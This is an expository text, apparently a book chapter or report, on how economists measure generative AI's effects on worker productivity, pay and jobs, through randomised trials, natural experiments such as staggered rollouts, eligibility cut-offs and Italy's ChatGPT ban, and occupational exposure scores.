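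The control group took 27 minutes on average to complete the second task. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, a reduction of about 40%, and its work was 18% better. These are the effects of being offered ChatGPT. About 80% of the ChatGPT group used it, as did 10 to 20% of the control group. Dividing 11 minutes by the difference in use, 60 to 70 percentage points, gives a saving of 16 to 18 minutes for people who used ChatGPT only because the experiment offered it.

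Dropout can bring selection back into a randomised experiment, because people decide for themselves whether to leave. In Noy and Zhang's trial, 11% of the ChatGPT group dropped out, against 6% of the control group. If the slowest writers had left the ChatGPT group, the rest would have looked faster even if ChatGPT had no effect. Noy and Zhang could compare against everyone's first task, and their results also held when they calculated bounds that allow for the uneven dropout.

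The tasks suited ChatGPT because they needed clear, generic prose and no knowledge of a particular company, and the researchers could describe each one in a short prompt. A third of the ChatGPT group submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and raw ChatGPT output earned grades as high as those of the people who used it. The trial therefore measured how well GPT-3.5 writes a press release at least as much as how much it helps a professional during a working week.

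In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested how the effect of AI depends on the choice of task. They gave GPT-4, then the most capable model, to randomly chosen consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Of the 758 participants, 385 worked on 18 small tasks about developing a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The other 373 worked on a business case that the researchers had picked because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Without AI, 84% of consultants got the case right, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received an overview of how to write prompts.

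A real consulting job includes both kinds of task in proportions that nobody has measured, so averaging the two results wouldn't give AI's effect on the job. Random assignment removes selection among workers but not among tasks, because the researchers choose the tasks.

A trial inside a consulting firm also can't show what AI does for workers with less schooling, because the firm hires people with similar degrees and test scores. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial outside firms in which 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 solved business problems. Imas reports that the participants were Argentine and that the assistant was based on GPT-4.1, a newer model. Better-educated participants outscored the others by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it. When everyone then worked without AI, the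 gap was only modestly narrower than before.

People who work faster with AI can also learn less, which an employer who cared only about current output would miss. Imas describes a trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it.

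### Developers at three companies

Researchers have tested programming more than any other occupation, because software teams already log their work. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an early trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers with Copilot wrote a simple web server 55.8% faster than those without it. But the trial used only one exercise, of a kind that probably appeared often in the model's training data.

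In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied 4,867 developers in their real jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the randomised trials themselves between 2022 and 2023 and shared the data. The main outcome was the number of pull requests (code changes submitted for review) that developers completed each week. Developers who used Copilot because they were randomly given access completed 26% more. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

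Cui and colleagues also estimated Copilot's effect without using the lottery, with a difference-in-differences comparison of developers before and after they adopted it. Few studies allow a check of how far a non-experimental estimate can be from an experimental one. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Effect of Copilot on weekly pull requests | Comparing adopters with others | Using the lottery |
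|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7.6% (2.5) | 27.4% (12.9) |
| Accenture | 52.7% (9.5) | 17.9% (18.7) |
| Electronics manufacturer | 1.7% (2.5) | 54.0% (42.6) |
| Combined | 6.2% (1.7) | 26.1% (10.3) |

The comparison of adopters gives a lower estimate than the lottery at Microsoft and a higher one at Accenture, so an analyst couldn't correct for selection by always lowering such estimates. Its standard errors are much smaller, but they don't account for selection bias. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the lottery estimates are so noisy, and some may be real, because those estimates describe only the developers whom the offer persuaded to adopt the tool.

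The estimates are noisy largely because take-up was low. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, 8.5% of the developers with access signed up. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but in April the company opened Copilot to everyone, because developers in the control group had heard about such tools and were asking for them. Take-up therefore differed substantially between the two groups for only about two months. Accenture abandoned another trial when it laid off 42% of the participants. Including the incomplete data from that trial lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

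Pull requests also vary in size, so a developer with AI might submit more of them by splitting the same job into smaller pieces. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the code after developers adopted Copilot, which is mildly reassuring. But at Accenture, the success rate for compiling code fell by about 17%.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, designed a trial to avoid artificial tasks and measures of output that can rise without more useful work being done. For the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large public software projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years and the project had over a million lines of code.

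The researchers randomised tasks, not people. Each developer listed work that their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on it. Because the developers had defined each task before the flip, they couldn't make AI look good by splitting the work into smaller pieces. The trial ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The researchers paid developers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

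The measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The developers forecast −24%. When the trial was over, they estimated that AI had given them −20%. The measured result was +19%: tasks took longer with AI. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted −39% and −38%.

The confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, so the slowdown may have been small. Random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Adjusting for this with the developers' forecasts of each task's difficulty reduced the estimated slowdown from 34%, the difference in raw averages, to 19%.

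Screen recordings suggest that developers lost time dealing with the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what it produced. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best, where experts need the least help and the AI lacks knowledge that nobody has written down. Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows programmers in general, and they expected smaller or newer projects to benefit more.

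Hourly pay rewards slowness, as some readers objected, but participants received it whether or not AI was allowed, so it can explain the result only if it slowed them more when they had AI. The sample of 16 and the use of tools from early 2025 are better reasons for caution.

The gap of about 40 percentage points between felt and measured speed is more generally important than the slowdown itself. The developers weren't poor judges of time, since their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with how long tasks actually took. But they did each task only once, with or without AI, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for less time. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that, mostly outside the trial, they had often lost the time AI saved by browsing social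 media for longer than a prompt took to run.

Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them, including the Census Bureau's, also rely on workers to imagine how long their work would have taken without it. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team, depending on how METR worded the question. Both can be true, because a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day but have little need for the dashboard.

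The answers may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public work for two of them and judged that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen users may have been more likely to reply. Still, nobody knows how large the usual exaggeration is. According to METR, its 2025 trial is the only study to have compared the same people's perceived and measured gains on the same measure, and it had 16 participants.

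### Developers who refused to work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that carry out a whole job on their own. The data covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026 and warned readers not to trust them. For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new developers, they took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

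METR distrusted these numbers because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join, since joining meant doing half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. The participant who wrote about the first trial had also held back work that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

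Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would halve the time on three of them and make no difference to the other seven, so it would save 3 hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the estimated saving is zero. The other seven are still randomly assigned, and zero is correct for them, but it misses the 15% saving across all ten tasks.

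Other selection happened after the coin flip, which is worse in principle because it breaks the randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the hardest of them, the tasks left in the no-AI group are easier than those in the AI group. The two groups then no longer have the same average Y0, and AI looks less useful than it is. METR thought this was a smaller problem than the missing people and tasks. METR also had trouble measuring time, because developers would start something else while an agent worked.

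METR concluded that its estimates probably understate the true gain, because developers held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. This argument depends on AI really being most helpful on those tasks. The first trial had shown that developers' expectations could be badly wrong on average, but someone who overrates AI in general can still know which tasks suit it, especially when an agent might finish in two hours a job that would take 20 by hand. METR's conclusion is therefore plausible, but the data can't show how large the understatement is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates a 20% speedup under assumptions chosen to favour a large one.

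METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Shorter, better-paid trials might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. If researchers set the tasks, developers couldn't withhold any, but the tasks would again be the artificial exercises that METR had set out to avoid. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would prevent them from withholding individual tasks, but more people would refuse to join and the estimates would be less precise. METR is also looking at coding records, which would reintroduce selection, and better questionnaires, which would again measure how fast developers think they work.

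The same pressure had ended Microsoft's Copilot trial in 2023, when the tool only completed lines of code. The pressure grows as tools improve, because participants lose more by working without them.

### What a perfect trial would leave out

Even if everyone joined a trial, submitted all their work and followed their random assignment, it would measure only how a tool affects some workers while the rest of the economy stays the same.

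Pay is the clearest omission from these experiments, because an employer has no reason to give a raise to people who won a six-month licence in a lottery. Random assignment also doesn't solve the missing intercept problem, because a fall in the whole occupation's pay would affect workers with and without licences equally.

Hiring depends on customer demand as well as on how fast people work. Noy and Zhang point out that if programming became much cheaper, people might buy so much more of it that employment rose, whereas demand for advertising copy might not grow as much. Measuring how quickly people finish a task can't show how demand will respond. A trial also can't distinguish new business from contracts that freelancers with AI take from freelancers without it.

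Trials that hand out only a few licences can't show what happens when a whole organisation changes how it works. In the Microsoft 365 trial, the typical participant had one close colleague with the assistant. People used it most in video meetings, yet they spent as much time in meetings as before, presumably because nobody can shorten a meeting alone. In its first design, METR fixed the tasks in advance, deliberately excluding gains from work that becomes worth doing only because AI makes it quicker.

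Few trials measure money, jobs or hours. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, comes closest to measuring earnings, because its participants were small business owners, whose profit is their pay. Imas reports that the trial randomly assigned 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to either a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which they could consult for five months, or a standard business guide. On average, the assistant made no detectable difference to revenue or profit, but businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been doing badly did about 8 to 10% worse.

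In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Kim, Kim and Koning randomised information about using AI instead of access to it, in a trial designed to study company performance. Some of the 515 fast-growing start-ups learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, and they found 44% more uses for it than the rest. The trial therefore estimated the effect of knowing what to do with AI among firms that could all buy it. For many employers, this may be more relevant than the effect of AI itself.

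The largest trial with a direct measure of labour tested software that reads medical scans, not a chatbot. Imas reports that researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings for the AI group and found 29% more cancers in it. Because the trial randomised patients rather than radiologists, it can't show whether clinics cut posts, cut hours or screened more women.

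None of the employee trials described here tracked wages. What economists know about AI's effect on pay and hours therefore comes mostly from studies like Humlum and Vestergaard's, which linked surveys to government records. *The impact of GenAI on jobs and work organization*, a brief for the International Labour Organization by Merola, Ernst and colleagues, finds that the gains from individual tasks have not yet shown up as higher output, earnings or working hours. More workplace trials are under way. According to the trial registry entry *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a large technology company randomised AI tools among its sales and support staff in 2024 and 2025, with customers' satisfaction and business success among the outcomes. Another registered trial, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* (2026), examines how AI changes work with colleagues and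 supervisors and is due to end in February 2027.

By the time such results appear, the tools will have changed. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews the main productivity studies and classifies every tool they tested as autocomplete or a chat assistant, not an agent that works alone. That is slightly too strong, since METR's developers could use Cursor's agent in early 2025. But forecasters who put a 26% gain from autocomplete, or a 40% gain from GPT-3.5, into a model of the 2030s are using measurements of products that most workers have already replaced. METR's second trial came closest to testing current agents, but missing participants and tasks also damaged it more than any other trial.

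## Staggered rollouts, eligibility cut-offs and sudden bans

Developers can turn down a trial that would make them do half their work without AI, but they have much less say over a training timetable, an eligibility rule or a government ban. When one of these determines who has a tool, access may have little to do with how well each person would have done without it, so economists can sometimes use the timetable, rule or ban in place of random assignment. They call such cases natural experiments.

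### Giving a tool to workers in waves

When a firm can't give everyone a new tool at once, the workers still waiting form a comparison group. Their outcomes show roughly what would have happened to the other workers without the tool. Economists call this a staggered rollout and analyse it with difference-in-differences, which compares each worker's change from the month they got the tool with the change among those still waiting.

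The rollout order need not be random, and a firm may even start with its best staff. But parallel trends must hold, so the order must be unrelated to how fast people would have improved without the tool. People also must not change how they work because they know the tool is coming.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. A program built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. The vendor had trained it further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Most of the rollout happened in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, two years before ChatGPT.

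Workers started using the tool at different times because only two of the vendor's employees taught the three-hour training session and the firm had a fixed budget for the tool. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. As a result, people doing the same job in the same office started months apart. The share of the average team with the tool rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021.

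Managers chose which customer-support agents got the AI tool first, and the agents they chose were already better. Agents who never got the tool resolved 1.7 chats an hour. Those who did get it resolved 2.0 an hour beforehand and 2.5 afterwards, so 0.3 of the 0.8 gap between users and non-users predated the tool. With controls only for month and location, the estimated effect was 0.47 chats an hour, or 24%. When the researchers compared each agent's output before and after getting the tool and allowed for growing experience, the estimate fell to 0.30, or 15%.

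The 15% estimate would still be too high if managers had picked agents who were about to improve. The researchers checked this using an instrument, the date when the first person on an agent's team got the tool, which depends less on the agent's own prospects. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 chats an hour. This counts against favouritism as the source of the gain, but the difference also suggests that the size of the effect is less certain than a single figure of 15% implies.

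The firm had run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. Its results were similar, but the researchers didn't know who had been in the control group, so they had to compare the pilot's users with everyone else who lacked the tool.

The weakest fifth of agents resolved 36% more chats an hour with the tool, while the strongest fifth saw no gain and a slight drop in quality. Agents in their first month gained the most, and those with more than a year's experience did not become more productive. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no tool. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt how top agents work.

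A pattern like this can appear even if the tool has no effect. People who happen to have a bad month before getting the tool will usually do better afterwards, and those who had a good month will usually do worse. The researchers checked the raw data for this and found that output rose at every skill level, including among the strongest agents.

### Why early users can make bad controls

In a staggered rollout, the standard regression can compare new users with people who already have the tool, as well as with people who don't. This doesn't bias the estimate if the tool's effect is immediate and constant, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the effect grows over time.

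Suppose a tool adds two chats a day in a worker's first month with it and six in the second, and nothing else changes:

| Chats resolved per day | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, which gets the tool in month 2 | 20 | 22 | 26 |
| Team B, which gets the tool in month 3 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Team C, which never gets it | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With only teams A and B in the data, the regression averages two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, team A improves by two chats and team B stays the same, which gives the correct estimate of 2. Between months 2 and 3, team B improves by two chats when it gets the tool. Team A now serves as the control, but it improves by four because its members are still learning, so the estimate is 2 − 4, or −2. The two estimates average to zero, although the tool helped everyone who had it.

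Econometricians have developed several methods that avoid this mistake by using only people who don't have the tool yet, or never get it, as controls. Measured against team C, team A gains 2 and then 6, and team B gains 2, which gives the correct average of 3.3. But these controls run out as a tool spreads. If there were no team C, nobody would be left in month 3 to show how team A would have done without the tool.

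At the customer-support firm, the older and newer methods produced similar estimates. The gain grew slightly in the second month and then held steady, so there was little growth to distort the comparison. The choice of method matters more for tools whose users keep improving for a year, or whose makers release better versions every few months.

### Broadband in Norway

A rollout can also reach different places at different times. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) uses a Norwegian public programme that built broadband access points. Limited funding delayed the programme in some areas, so when firms there got access depended on its progress. Broadband improved the labour outcomes and productivity of skilled workers and worsened those of unskilled workers. According to What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evaluations of economic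 policy, skilled workers' wages rose and unskilled workers' wages fell, perhaps because broadband took over some of the tasks that unskilled workers did best.

The design fails if planners first connected towns whose economies were already growing quickly. But a general boom would tend to raise everybody's pay, so it poorly explains why some workers gained and others lost. A boom confined to industries that employ graduates is harder to rule out.

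Comparing areas or firms can also capture losses among clerks who never went online, which a comparison of individual users would miss.

### Eligibility cut-offs

Some tools and subsidies go only to people or firms on one side of a cut-off. Suppose a website gives each developer a score from 0 to 100, with scores spread evenly, and offers a free coding tool to those who score at least 80. Without the tool, developers make one contribution a week for every ten points of their score, and the tool adds one more a week.

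Developers with the tool average a score of 90 and make ten contributions a week, while the rest average 40 and make four. The gap of six is mostly selection bias. But a developer just below the cut-off makes eight contributions and one just above it makes nine, and that difference of one is the tool's effect. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design, because they fit a regression line on each side of the cut-off and measure the break between them.

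The key assumption is that, without the tool, output would have changed smoothly across the cut-off score of 80. This fails if developers can push their scores over 80, since the most determined will do so. It also fails if reaching 80 brings something else, such as a badge that attracts job offers.

The example also assumes that everybody above the cut-off uses the tool and nobody below it does. Otherwise researchers have to divide the jump in output by the jump in use, as they do in trials that randomise only the offer of a tool.

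Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, used a cut-off like this at GitHub. When the company began selling Copilot in June 2022, it gave free access to people who maintained the most important open-source projects (software that anyone may use and modify). An internal ranking of projects determined who qualified. According to an earlier version, *Generative AI and Distributed Work* (2024), developers didn't know the ranking, so they could hardly have manipulated it. The researchers followed 187,489 developers for two years. Those who qualified spent a larger share of their activity on code and a smaller share on managing projects. They also worked more on their own, and the shift was larger among less able developers.

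These results are shares, which can mislead about output. If someone does 50 coding tasks and 50 management tasks a month, then drops 20 of the management tasks, their coding share rises from 50% to 62.5% even though they write no more code.

Developers who missed the cut-off for free access could still buy Copilot for $10 a month, students got it free, and from February 2023 employers could provide it. The estimate therefore describes people who used Copilot only because they qualified for free access. Two of the researchers worked for Microsoft and GitHub, which sell Copilot, and GitHub supported the study financially.

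A cut-off can be used to estimate the effect only for people close to it. In the example, the jump at 80 would still be one contribution a week even if the tool added three for a developer who scores 20. The GitHub developers near the cut-off maintained leading projects and had years of experience. The researchers argue that their findings extend to other knowledge workers, partly because volunteers and people working for an employer responded in similar ways. But both groups were maintainers, so the similarity is weak evidence about a junior programmer at an insurance company, or about anyone who doesn't write code.

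### Subsidies for computers and machines

Economists have used cut-offs in tax law to study earlier technologies. In *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do*, Gaggl and Wright used a British tax allowance for investment in information and communication technology. Only small firms qualified, so those slightly too large could serve as the comparison. They found that the technology mainly complemented non-routine mental work, such as analysis, and that firms reorganised in ways associated with greater inequality among their staff. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that the technology replaced some routine office work, though less than long-run studies had suggested, and had no effect on manual work.

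Firm size is an awkward cut-off because governments attach many other rules to it, from accounting requirements to employment law, and a difference at the limit might come from one of those. Firms near the limit might also put off hiring to keep the allowance, which would make the allowance look like a cause of slow growth. Results for firms near the limit are also weak evidence about a bank with 50,000 staff.

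A subsidy also gives the firm both technology and money. A firm that saves £20,000 in tax on computers can spend the money on another employee, and the new job will look like an effect of the computers. This is much less of a problem with Copilot, because free access was worth about $100 a year.

Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (*Winners and Losers of Technology Grants*, 2025) studied European Union subsidies that helped small and medium-sized Finnish firms buy machinery, including robots, between 1994 and 2018. Their main design compares firms that won grants with closely matched firms that applied and lost, using the text of the applications and ordinary firm data. This removes one kind of selection, since every firm in the sample wanted the machines. The main design doesn't use a cut-off, but the appendix to a 2022 version, *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill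 Demand*, includes a regression discontinuity as an additional analysis.

The grants raised employment and left the mix of skills unchanged. *Essays in Structural and Technological Change* (Stenhammar, 2024) reports that firms used them mainly to expand production rather than automate existing work. But officials who award grants look for firms with good prospects. If they chose winners using information that wasn't in the written applications, the winners would have grown faster than rejected applicants even without the grant, and part of the estimated rise in employment would be selection bias.

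### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A ban removes a tool from keen and reluctant users alike, so users don't choose when they lose it. Researchers compare how outcomes changed in the country with the ban and in similar countries over the same days. The comparison works if nothing else made the countries diverge at that time.

An estimate based on a national ban is an average over everyone in the country, including people who never used the tool. Suppose 30% of a country's developers use a chatbot, half of them find a way round the ban, and those who lose the chatbot produce 20% less. Output across all developers falls by 0.30 × 0.50 × 20%, or 3%. To recover the 20% effect, researchers would need to know what share of developers stopped using the chatbot, which they usually don't know.

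At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban about four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), released within weeks of the block, compared more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. It reported that Italian output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. This was hard to believe because ChatGPT was only four months old, and even if every user had stopped work completely, output could have halved only if those users had produced at least half of it.

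*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this result with one from a larger sample. It followed over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it began. Italians' overall output did not change significantly, though they resolved fewer reported problems in their software. Less experienced Italian users became about 8 or 9% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their code. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code with errors they couldn't recognise. Placebo tests that moved the start of the ban to a week earlier, or to just before Easter 2022, showed little effect.

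In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over a much longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT lowered output by 6.4%, and novices' output depended on it the most. Italian developers also used fewer new programming languages during the ban. When ChatGPT returned, they did 9.6% more of the work that helps colleagues, such as reviewing code.

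Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few, because software takes weeks of design, coding and testing. A short window also covers the days when people are most disrupted or busiest finding a substitute. But a longer window leaves more time for unrelated events to affect one country. Italy, unlike France, has a public holiday on 25 April, for example. Adding more developers to the sample doesn't solve this, because a holiday affects all the Italians at once.

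The two studies also measure output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues combined new projects, code contributions and pull requests. Each result could be right for its own measure, but the effect on novices changes direction with the time window and the measure, so it is weak evidence for any policy.

Neither study shows what would happen without generative AI. GitHub Copilot still worked in Italy, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Some people did lose access, because employers often forbid these networks on work computers. Still, evasion would tend to shrink the estimated effect.

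*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, makes a closer comparison. It compares Italian and foreign financial analysts who covered the same company, so that news about the company affected both. During the ban, the Italian analysts' reports contained less AI-written text, and the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts. The measure of AI-written text shows that the ban changed what the analysts did.

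Taking a tool away may not simply reverse the effect of having it. The customer-support software sometimes crashed, which amounted to a ban lasting minutes or hours. During crashes, agents who had been using it still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the gain was larger the longer they had used it. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, although crashes were rare and the estimates are noisy. An estimate based on a ban would miss this lasting benefit and so understate the tool's effect. It could also overstate the effect if people who have built their routine around a tool work worse for a few days after losing it than if they had never had it.

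### When a company demands more output

An employer's order to use AI is usually a poor natural experiment, even though management, not the workers, chooses the date. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

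The tool and the target changed together, so this doubling doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Developers who know that managers are counting pull requests may work longer hours, split one job into several pull requests, or neglect uncounted work. Better AI models and automatic code reviewers also reached the whole company during the period, and the target applied to every group of developers.

The researchers therefore looked at what happened when each developer first used AI. Choice is a problem here, because early users had already been submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues. The estimates also vary with the method:

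| How the researchers adjusted for changes over time | Rise in monthly pull requests after starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| One adjustment for the whole period after the announcement | 42% |
| A separate adjustment for every month | 22% |
| Only developers not using AI yet as controls, first method | 18% |
| Only developers not using AI yet as controls, second method | 14% |

Neither of the last two estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level. Both are lower than the others, whereas better controls raised the estimate in the example with three teams. Output at this company climbed steeply for everyone in early 2026, and the simplest method counted part of that climb as an effect of AI. He and his colleagues think the newer methods overcorrect by treating some of the growing benefit of experience with AI as a general trend.

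The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. About 12 percentage points of this came when developers started using AI. The rest depends on a link between output and the amount of AI-written code a developer had accumulated. But someone who becomes more productive for any reason will also accumulate more AI-written code, and they acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A gain of 12 to 18% from starting to use AI is better supported than the 46%.

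A developer who decides in July to chase the target may also start using AI and change their working habits that month. The researchers found little evidence of cheating. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting work into pieces would have made it shorter, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Longer code isn't necessarily more useful, though, particularly when AI writes it. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The automatic reviewers that took over also served developers who didn't use AI themselves, so any help they gave would not have shown up in the comparison.

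### Which of these studies measured pay or jobs

| Study | What decided who had the technology | Result for pay or employment |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Training places and a fixed budget | Not measured |
| Akerman and colleagues | Funding for broadband | Higher wages for skilled workers, lower for unskilled |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | GitHub's ranking | Not measured |
| Gaggl and Wright | Tax rule for small firms | More inequality within firms |
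| Hirvonen and colleagues | Grant decisions | Higher employment, same mix of skills |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Italy's ban | Not measured |
| He and colleagues | Developers' own choice, after a company order | Not measured |

All the studies that measured pay or employment covered older technologies. Governments distributed broadband and machinery subsidies to whole areas or firms, and governments also record what firms pay. Generative AI has mostly reached people through a single employer or website, which records chats or code but not wages. Italy's ban ended before most employers would have reviewed salaries.

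Managers at the customer-support firm estimated that bonuses for meeting performance targets made up 20 to 40% of an agent's pay. If the firm kept its targets the same, agents with the tool would have earned larger bonuses. If it raised the targets to match the faster pace, agents still waiting for the tool would have earned less. Pay records could have shown which happened, but the researchers had none. They also had no data on how many agents the firm later hired.

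## How occupations are scored for exposure to AI

Rollouts and bans have left some workers with generative AI and others without it, but none came with data on pay. Government surveys record pay and employment for every occupation, but the surveys that ask workers about AI are usually too small to give reliable rates of use for each occupation. Economists therefore often score occupations for exposure, meaning how much of their work AI could do or assist. They then compare what happened to high-scoring and low-scoring occupations after ChatGPT's release.

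When an exposure score comes from a description of the job, an individual worker's choices don't affect it. An accountant who uses ChatGPT every day gets the same score as a colleague who has never opened it. More able workers and growing firms tend to adopt AI first, but this can't bias a comparison between whole occupations. Such a comparison also captures AI's effects on non-users who do the same job.

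Workers in exposed occupations still differ from other workers in pay and education. Anthropic, the AI company, used its own exposure score to compare the most exposed quarter of American workers with the 30% who had no exposure. In the three months before ChatGPT's release, the exposed group earned 47% more, and 17.4% of its members had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. If something other than AI hurt or helped well-paid graduates after 2022, its effect will look like an effect of AI in a comparison by exposure.

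### From a list of tasks to a score

Most scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks people do in each occupation. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a version with 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations to build the score that most later studies rely on. Three of the paper's four researchers worked at OpenAI.

"GPTs are GPTs" rates each task by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. A task gets E1 if the model could do this alone, E2 if it would need extra software that could be built around the model, and E0 otherwise. O\*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and core tasks count twice as much in the occupation's score.

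Here is the calculation for a receptionist, with tasks and ratings invented to show the arithmetic:

| Task | Type | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greet visitors | Core | 0.2 | E0 |
| Answer calls and pass on messages | Core | 0.2 | E2 |
| Schedule appointments | Core | 0.2 | E2 |
| Write letters and emails | Core | 0.2 | E1 |
| Proofread documents | Supplemental | 0.1 | E1 |
| Tidy the reception area | Supplemental | 0.1 | E0 |

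The receptionist's E1 tasks have a combined weight of 0.3 and the E2 tasks 0.4. Eloundou and colleagues calculate three scores from these totals. The lowest, α, includes only E1 tasks, so the receptionist gets 0.3. The main one, β, adds half of the E2 weight, which gives 0.5. The highest, ζ, adds all of it, which gives 0.7. Across real occupations, the average scores from human raters were 0.14 for α, 0.30 for β and 0.46 for ζ. On the main score, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half.

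The half weight on E2 tasks is a choice about how much credit to give software that doesn't exist yet. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi argue in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) that no data can settle that choice. They built a newer index with the same ratings and adjusted it to match the use of Anthropic's Claude. Their index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 score does when E2 tasks get half weight, but more when they get none. An analyst could therefore report either a rise or a fall in exposure since 2023, depending only on the weight.

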